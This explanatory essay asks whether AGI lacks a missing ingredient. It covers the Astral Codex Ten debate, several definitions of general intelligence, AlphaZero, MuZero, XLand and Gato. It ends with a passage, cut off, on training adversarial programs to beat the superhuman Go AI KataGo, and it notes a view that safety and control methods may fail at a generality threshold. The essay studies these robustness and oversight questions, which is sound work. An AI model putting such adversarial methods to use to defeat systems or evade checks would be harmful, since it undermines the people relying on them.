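# Is AGI Missing a Known Ingredient? Narrow AI, General Intelligence and Catastrophic Risk

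## The claim that something is missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities. Some definitions cover everything a human mind can do, others only most office work. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well on one task or a closely defined family of tasks, such as playing chess. Many people who accept that AGI is possible still believe that present systems lack something it requires, and that there is no need to worry about an AI catastrophe until somebody finds what is missing.

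In the summer of 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander and his readers argued over that belief. The argument began with his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to a newspaper article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had urged people to worry about existing narrow AI and stop worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Several readers thought he had a point. Eugene Norman wrote that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because nothing in the algorithms could become self-aware. Chris Thomas agreed that algorithms "quite literally lack the necessary components to become a general super intelligence." He compared an algorithm to a hired thug in a comic book, capable of great harm but always acting on somebody else's orders.

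Another reader in the same Astral Codex Ten thread offered an analogy. A Stone Age builder who sees a vision of a modern skyscraper may conclude that he needs a much bigger pile of rocks, but no pile will work because rock has the wrong material properties. His descendants will need iron, high-strength steel, algebra and a theory of mechanics, and stacking rocks teaches almost nothing about any of them. A further comment was that the builder might be right that tall buildings are dangerous, but he is in no position to do anything about it.

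A missing ingredient, or "magic ingredient", is an ability or mechanism that AGI requires, that current systems lack, and that more of the current methods would not supply. A system that is bad at something but gets better with more training is not missing an ingredient in this sense.

### How the systems work

Alexander thought his readers were using the word "algorithm" for the wrong thing. The way developers build these systems helps explain why.

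A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Large networks have billions of weights, and their values determine what the network does. A program sets these values through training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network is good at the task. The procedure for adjusting the weights is called the learning algorithm, and the network with its final weights is called the trained system. Developers usually freeze the weights before they release a system, so the product people use has normally stopped learning in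 this sense.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, which itself supplies the right answers. Developers then usually train it further on feedback and on tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and responding to results. Developers can turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and running it in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again.

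### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander called the distinction between narrow and general AI "a spook". He allowed that the terms might be useful, but thought that anyone who took them for a real boundary would end up confused. He suggested that people who call algorithms narrow are thinking of finished products, such as a formula that decides parole from a few numbers like the seriousness of the crime and the offender's age. Nobody could make that formula play chess, and it will not become superintelligent.

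Alexander argued that a learning algorithm can be neither wholly narrow nor wholly general. The one behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it couldn't learn rocket design, which isn't a board game it could practise against itself. He expected later algorithms to broaden in stages, from any board game to video games, then to skills like writing and art (where he placed the field in 2021), then to whole careers, and finally to acting in the world in pursuit of long-term goals. He was worried about the far end of this series. One reader objected that Alexander had treated one thing as two, since the beginner and the expert Go player are the same network before and after practice. That is a fair description of the network, but it doesn't refute Alexander's main point that the same procedure can produce experts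 at quite different games.

Later in the post, Alexander put the idea more boldly. Systems such as AlphaGo (DeepMind's earlier Go program) and GPT (OpenAI's series of language models) seemed to him to consist of "a blob of learning-ability", a plan for pointing the blob at a particular problem, and a lot of training data. OpenAI had made programs that wrote essays, composed music and made pictures by pointing much the same blob at different collections of data, without needing a separate brilliant team and theory for each. Alexander thought brains worked in a similar way. To him, a human brain looked remarkably like a much bigger rat brain, so perhaps enlarging a basic working brain is most of what it takes to get human intelligence.

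If so, there may be no missing ingredient, and engineers may only need to enlarge the blob of learning-ability and aim it. But the comparison with rats is weaker support than the record of the programs, because it suggests what happens when a brain gets bigger and leaves open whether an artificial network has the same basic design. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made nearly this objection, saying that human brains have a blob of learning-ability but also other things, on which engineers seemed to be making much less progress.

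Other readers tried to say what the blob could not do. One, who had done some AI research at university, compared it to gunpowder, which is a good propellant but cannot reach space in any quantity, because that takes a different kind of fuel system. On this view, current learning algorithms rely on brute force and a lot of unreported human tinkering. Another reader argued that training adjusts a network's weights but cannot change its fixed sequence of calculations, so the network cannot learn a procedure that repeats as many times as a problem requires. As evidence, this reader pointed out that the language models of the day could add three-digit numbers but struggled with five-digit ones. A third reader thought the programs could not come up with new ideas, and asked for a program that could invent a game and then become good at it.

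The people who proposed these ingredients did not agree on which one mattered. Some of them may still be right, but the disagreement suggests that they were more sure something was missing than they were of what it was.

Alexander had three candidates of his own, all advantages that people still held over machines. The first was the human body and nervous system, which gather experience of the world far better than the robots of the time could. The second was speed of learning. A person gets good at chess after a few thousand games, while a program needed vastly more, though he suspected that this might only reflect the larger size of the human blob. He was much less confident about the third, the system that governs human motivation and attention. Something like it might appear by itself once developers trained a learner on tasks that called for it, or people might depend on a lot of inbuilt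 structure, without which an AI would never quite behave like an agent. He thought this was where progress was most likely to require a real conceptual advance.

One reader took that worry further. A super-intelligent capybara with ordinary capybara instincts would still eat, sleep and sit in the water, only more skilfully. The reader argued that human drives look hard-coded, so a motivated AI is unlikely to emerge by accident from pattern-recognition research. Somebody would have to build the motivation in deliberately, and that person would control it. Because motivation was the missing ingredient, this reader worried more about people using AI as a weapon than about AI acting for itself.

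### The claim in 2026

The best systems of December 2026 are far stronger than anything in that discussion. As Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the help of its model Claude, and independent mathematicians verified the 17-million-line computer proof. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model has also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Yet the model still fails most of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, scoring 41.3 percent according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

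People once said that Go programs lacked something needed for general intelligence, and they now say the same of LLMs. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander summarizes a popular version of the claim that bears on catastrophe, which is that LLMs can never be AGI, AGI needs a new paradigm, and it is therefore too far off to worry about. He names two prominent sceptics, who differ over how much has to change. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, thinks that the first AGIs may still come from deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) but will not be LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning with something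 else.

Alexander's own doubts have shifted. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He still calls current systems confused and "unagentic", which recalls his worry about motivation. But he now lists memory and continuous learning among the things that might delay AGI, because the notes that AI systems keep for themselves may turn out to be a poor substitute.

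### The argument in six steps

People seldom spell out the whole route from "something is missing" to "there is no need to worry". Written out, it has six steps:

1. Today's AI systems are narrow.
2. AGI needs an ingredient that they lack.
3. We know this, and we know that current methods will not supply it.
4. So AGI is far off.
5. Only AGI could cause a catastrophe.
6. So catastrophe is not a present concern.

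Most of the debate goes into step 2, but a person can accept step 2 and still reject any of the next three.

Step 3, a claim about what people know, is much more demanding than step 2, which is a claim about machines. The reader with the gunpowder analogy was quite sure that current methods would not reach AGI, but conceded that this was impossible to prove and that he could be wrong. Alexander was even less certain about motivation in 2021, when he thought it might require an advance or might emerge during ordinary training. Suspicions like these can be reasonable, but they are a poor basis for ruling anything out.

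Step 4 also needs an assumption about how long discoveries take. The reader who thought that networks could not learn repeating procedures expected somebody to fix the problem within 10 to 20 years, and predicted a large jump in ability when that happened. Another reader, who judged progress by how messy a problem the software could handle, guessed that AGI was centuries away. A third doubted that current methods would scale up to AGI but said that nobody who shared this doubt should be complacent, because it is hard to predict how many breakthroughs are necessary, and they could come at any time. Alexander argues similarly in 2026 that even if LLMs cannot become AGI, the conclusion drawn from this does not follow.

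On step 5, one reader in 2021 saw no route from narrow AI to superintelligence. Another replied that software working against human interests in finance or the electricity supply could be devastating without dominating the world. A third imagined joining a system that excels at winning to one that excels at writing, then asking the pair for five statements that would bring down the government of Canada. This reader thought the combination would want nothing and would not be generally intelligent, but would still do what its user asked.

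The doubt about each step also accumulates. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident of step 2, and 80 percent confident of each of steps 3, 4 and 5, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If any of them is false, the argument doesn't establish step 6, though step 6 could still be true for some other reason.

Even if steps 4 and 5 hold, step 6 does not quite follow. A distant danger can be a present concern if preparing for it takes a long time, so the argument must also assume that nothing useful can be done yet. That assumption is the moral of the Stone Age analogy. It is a claim about what today's research can achieve, and someone could reject it while agreeing that AGI is a long way off.

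## Narrow and general: a difference of kind or of degree

The first of the six steps, that today's AI systems are narrow, needs a way to tell a narrow system from a general one. Researchers have proposed several, but they disagree about what generality is and how to measure it.

The disagreement is as old as the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included learning to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was built. Gubrud's definition is mostly about what a system can do, while Goertzel's also covers what it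 can learn to do. Most later definitions emphasize one or the other.

### Performance across many environments

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn intelligence into a number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. They scaled the rewards so that the total from any environment can never exceed 1. The score of an agent π is then

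Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

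Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, which add up to about 0.328. A specialist that earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25. An agent that earns half the reward in all three scores about 0.164, so the specialist ranks higher. If each weight were 1/3 instead, the specialist would score 0.33 and the other agent 0.5.

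The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, because it affects the length of each description. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable choice. In the example, though, two extra bits are enough to put the all-rounder ahead. If the first environment took 4 bits to describe instead of 2, the specialist would score 0.063 and the all-rounder 0.070. A measure of this kind can rank agents precisely, but the ranking depends partly on someone's decision about which environments matter most.

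The formula gives a sensibly low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has little weight in the formula, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing at other tasks. Legg and Hutter show that it would score below a very simple program that only records which action has brought the most reward in each situation. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

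Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The measure is still useful for saying what progress in AI would mean. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

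### Skill and the speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance at all. He argued that developers can give a system skill at a task either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

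Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure covers a chosen range of tasks and takes account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. This explains why chess seems to require intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities they could also use for other tasks. A chess program may have acquired the same skill in a completely different way.

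He also distinguishes degrees of generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those encountered before. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing thousands of others has local generalization. A robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee has broad generalization. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought that only humans and perhaps some other animals had it.

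This is the best case for treating generality as a matter of degree, because a system can gradually handle a wider range of tasks, need less practice, and depend less on new tasks resembling old ones. Measuring these changes is much harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions in Chollet's tradition may be too tight. Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, consists of visual puzzles, and a score on it may reflect a talent for such puzzles more than general intelligence.

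### Comparing machines with people

Other definitions compare systems with people. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, from 2023, separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do to that standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that a "competent" general system would match the median skilled adult at most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one would outperform everybody. AlphaGo is rated a virtuoso but narrow system, while the leading systems of about 2024 were general but only "emerging", the lowest rung.

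The framework has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. A framework that separates narrow from general systems is not evidence that a sharp boundary exists between them.

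In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition derived from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

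| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old by the standards of December 2026, so the scores are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging where AI stands. They show what researchers call a jagged profile, with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds can hide such gaps. For example, developers can give a model a very long text to consult, which makes up for some of what it cannot remember.

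A single total can hide a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes how the scores are averaged. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so scores of 100 and 0 average the same as two scores of 50. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, gives 50 for the balanced pair and 0 for the other. Fourati combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some that penalize low scores even more than the geometric, and gets 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

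GPT-5's score falls from 57 to 24 because Fourati treats each ability as something the others cannot replace, not because the model is any less capable. That assumption is reasonable for memory but more doubtful for, say, judging musical notes. The exact figure also depends on the tiny positive number Fourati substitutes for zeros, since any true zero would make the geometric average zero.

Google DeepMind's newer proposal does not combine scores into a single total. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, also list ten faculties, but theirs include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and leave out speed, which they would measure separately. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks it has never seen, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would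 then plot where the system falls among the people on each faculty. So far the paper has profiles only of hypothetical systems, because good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

### The case for a threshold

A system could in principle move up all of these scales gradually. Some people in AI safety think this picture of general intelligence is mistaken. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis sets out the view that a system either is an AGI or isn't, and that an AGI works differently from a system that isn't one.

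The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Adding memory to a system that falls just short of this cannot make it Turing-complete. Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar sense, since people can form a concept of anything from chess strategy to quantum mechanics and, with pen and paper, work through systems too large to hold in their heads.

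A general mind must be able to form concepts and to plan with a new concept as soon as it has formed it. Ruthenis asks the reader to imagine forgetting tic-tac-toe completely, hearing the rules again and having an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that plays at random. Most people would win easily, because they would see from the rules that the centre square is valuable, without first playing hundreds of bad games. On this account, an animal has to try a new fruit before it knows what to do about it.

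Ruthenis argues that LLMs do not do this. An LLM told that a made-up word equals −1 will answer 2 when asked for 3 plus that word. But it may do so by fitting the word into a pattern for variables that it already had. Its other abilities could likewise come from a huge stock of patterns, some very abstract, that it learned in training and cannot add to.

This is one of the most direct statements of the missing-ingredient claim, and Ruthenis also doubts that scaling up LLMs would supply what is missing. Yet Ruthenis is far more worried about catastrophe than the people who use the claim for reassurance. If generality arrives suddenly, safety methods tested on earlier systems may fail when they matter most.

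The first objections came in the comments under the post. One commenter pointed out that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, and that engineers crossed this threshold decades ago without making useful programs easy to find. Perhaps machines also passed the threshold for intelligence long ago, with most of the work still to do. The commenter also noted that playing strategic games, using language and making art had each once seemed to need a core of generality, but engineers had got machines to do them one at a time without finding such a core.

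They also disagreed about what sets people apart from other animals. The commenter thought that people and many animals learn in broadly the same way, and that people became more capable because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge over generations. Ruthenis replied that a species cannot have language and culture in the relevant sense without the general-purpose planner. Neither persuaded the other, and Ruthenis suspected that they would get no further without mathematical models and experiments.

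The commenter makes the stronger argument about Turing-completeness. The analogy shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but not that using new concepts in planning is one of them. A planner might use some new concepts well, others poorly and the rest not at all, which would be a difference of degree.

The threshold view is also hard to test. Ruthenis admits that a weak AGI would be very hard to tell from an advanced system without the property, and cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as one sign that LLMs had not yet crossed the threshold. That sign no longer applies, now that a mathematician at Anthropic has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, as Williams reported. A defender of the threshold can say either that Claude has crossed it or that stored patterns reach further than anyone expected. If the view allows both answers after such a result, it gives little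 help in deciding whether a particular system is narrow.

Kriuk (2026) argues for a difference of kind on other grounds in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. Kriuk accepts that scaling has greatly widened what models can do, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence" because a large model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. It remains the same network even when a decision tree would handle the task better. That is true, but an agent built on an LLM can write a decision-tree program and run it. A person would do much the same, rather than restructure their own brain.

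### The case that nobody is general

Another paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, 2026), rejects the comparison with people altogether. It argues that human intelligence is itself specialized and that its generality is an illusion. In its account, evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and people do not notice the other tasks because they cannot do them. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better.

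Chollet had collected similar evidence. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point. They handle shapes in two dimensions well, in three less well, and in four hardly at all. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, none of which drove human evolution, but could not survive on the surface of Venus.

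Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The reply is correct, but most possible problems interest nobody. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. As Chollet points out, that average weights all problems equally, while the ones that arise in this universe are a very special selection. "General" can mean broad without meaning unlimited, as it does for a general practitioner, who cannot treat every conceivable disease.

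The paper is more persuasive as advice about what to measure. It proposes a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to outdo people at anything important they do and to fill gaps in what they can do. The main test would be how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's position, except that he is willing to keep using "general" in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction.

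### Three hard cases

Everybody agrees that a chess engine is narrow. If generality is a matter of degree, the engine has great depth and almost no breadth. If generality requires crossing a threshold, the engine lacks it altogether. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the engine a specialist, like Carlsen but better. But unlike the engine, Carlsen could take up a new card game this evening. Goldfeder and colleagues also need to account for that difference, and they call it adaptability.

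The definitions disagree more sharply about an LLM that writes good code but cannot drive a car. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so such an LLM could in principle score 100. The DeepMind levels also concern non-physical tasks. A definition that required a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would rule out the LLM. On the threshold view, failing to drive proves little, since many people cannot drive either.

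How much practice the LLM and the person would need to learn to drive matters more. Alexander's distinction between a learning algorithm and a trained system is important here. An LLM with frozen weights may never learn to drive, but the algorithm that trained it might still produce a good driver from suitable data. Someone who calls the LLM narrow could mean the trained system or the learning algorithm, and only a limit on the algorithm would amount to a missing ingredient.

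The third case is a person who cannot read, who would lose most of the 10 points for reading and writing and a few more for speed and general knowledge. With a geometric average, a zero on that one ability would reduce the total to zero. Fourati considers averages this strict too harsh to use alone, and the example supports that view, because nobody thinks illiteracy removes general intelligence. Chollet would leave reading out of the test, since it is acquired, and look at how well the person picks up new skills. Ruthenis's view leads to the same conclusion, since the person can reason about an unfamiliar game without knowing the alphabet. The person lacks a skill but is able to acquire it. People who say that AI is missing something usually mean that it lacks this ability to acquire skills, and a list of tasks that a system fails today cannot establish that by itself.

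### What a change of definition would settle

Some disputes disappear once people agree on terms. Whether the LLM that cannot drive is an AGI depends on whether the definition includes driving. GPT-5 was 57 percent or 24 percent of the way to AGI, depending on how its scores are averaged. Whether humans are "general" depends mostly on whether the word means broad or unlimited. In all three cases, the two sides expect the same behavior from machines.

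Even if everyone stopped using the term AGI, they would still disagree about how many examples a system needs before it can do an unfamiliar job, and whether it still has the skill a month later. They would also disagree about whether learning one skill helps a system with others or each needs its own training, and whether one weak ability is holding back all the rest, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspect of memory. Only the threshold view predicts that ability will jump, and that methods for understanding and controlling earlier systems will stop working when it does.

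The role of step 1 in the argument also depends on which of these views is right. If generality comes in degrees, "today's systems are narrow" is incomplete until someone says how narrow they are and at what breadth the danger is supposed to begin. If there is a threshold, the statement is clear, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a system has crossed it. If people are specialists too, specialization has not stopped them from becoming the most powerful species on Earth, so it is no reason to think a machine harmless.

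## What game-playing networks learn and what they cannot do

Game-playing programs are the standard examples of narrow AI, and the best known are DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go was too subtle for anyone to write down good rules of thumb, so AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero replaced these with self-play, learning from games it played against itself. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

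### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that predicts the result of the game. The network's weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

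The search uses the network's guesses to look ahead. It plays out many imaginary lines of moves from the current position, and at each point on a line it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total tries" counts the tries of all moves from the same position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this version of the formula, in which Q runs from 0 to 1 and c is about 1.25 unless the number of tries is very large.

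The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has not tried much. Suppose the search has made 16 tries from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The network ranks A above B, but the search tries B next. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there. If the new position is worth 0.05, B's average falls to 0.45 and its score to about 0.71, so the search goes back to A. If it is worth 0.80, B's average rises to 0.60 and the search tries B again.

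AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move during training. Suppose it tries A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times. These counts become new probabilities of 25, 70 and 5 percent, which correct the network's initial estimates. AlphaZero uses the new probabilities to choose its move. In a match, it plays the move it tried most, which is B.

AlphaZero plays both sides of each game in this way. For every position it stores the search's probabilities, π, and the final result, z. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss:

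(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. If v is 0.2 and the player wins, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. In the example it is about 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network had given the three moves 25, 70 and 5 percent. The third term discourages large weights. The better network then guides a better search, which gives the network better probabilities to copy.

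Using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its network to focus the search on promising positions.

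### What the method takes for granted

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves and none for placing a Go stone, so it cannot play Go at all. The learning algorithm is broader, as Alexander pointed out, and it produced the Go and shogi players with almost identical settings. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, which is true of the algorithm but not of any player it trained.

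The algorithm has limits too. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and recognize when the game is over. Because the rules are complete, a simulated move has exactly the same effect as a real one. Every game ends with a clear result. Practice is also almost unlimited. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

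Few jobs are like the games these networks learn to play. A manager deciding whether to hire someone has no simulator of the applicant's next five years, no agreed way to score the outcome, and no chance to make the same decision a million times.

### Relaxing the conditions

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learned to play without being given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model that the system learned. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another part takes these numbers and a proposed action, then predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The numbers don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognize, as long as the network can use them to predict rewards, good moves and results accurately.

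MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set records for average performance across 57 Atari games. But the games still supplied a score, and MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the actual position. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there. The method also did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

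MuZero's developers tested it on games it had practised. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that could play games they had never practised. They built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the landscape, places the objects and gives each player a goal. The goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. The agent receives its goal along with its view of the world, so it can attempt a new game without further training.

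Training on a fixed set of games did not work well, so Stooke and colleagues kept changing the set, leaving out games that an agent had already mastered and games where it could not reliably do better than random actions. After about 700,000 games, the agent could score in every test game that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. About half an hour of training on a new task could greatly improve its performance.

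Scoring is a low bar, however, because an agent needs to satisfy its goal at only one of a game's 900 time steps. The test games also used the same controls, physics and small set of objects as the training games. Scoring in new combinations of these familiar parts is impressive, but it falls well short of what Chollet calls extreme generalization.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on many different tasks. The researchers converted words, images, button presses and robot movements into long sequences, then trained the network to predict the next item, much as an LLM predicts text. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitation, and for most control tasks it copied recordings of specialist systems trained by reinforcement learning. It reached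 at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might close this gap. They had kept Gato small, at about 1.2 billion weights, so that it could control a robot in real time.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether Gato's earlier training helped it learn new tasks. In all its block-stacking data, a red block went onto a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for a system trained on those demonstrations alone. But on Atari boxing, which Gato had not seen, a network with random starting weights seemed to learn better than any pretrained one. They suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the training data.

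So Gato's training helped with some new tasks but not others. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) also judged that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) described an agent built from a model already trained on text and images. The agent beat or nearly matched specialist systems on many tests, including games, robot control and software use. Some of Gato's weakness probably came from its size and starting point, which developers could improve without finding a new ingredient.

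### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even within a single game, superhuman skill can have surprising gaps. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs purely to beat it. These adversaries practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

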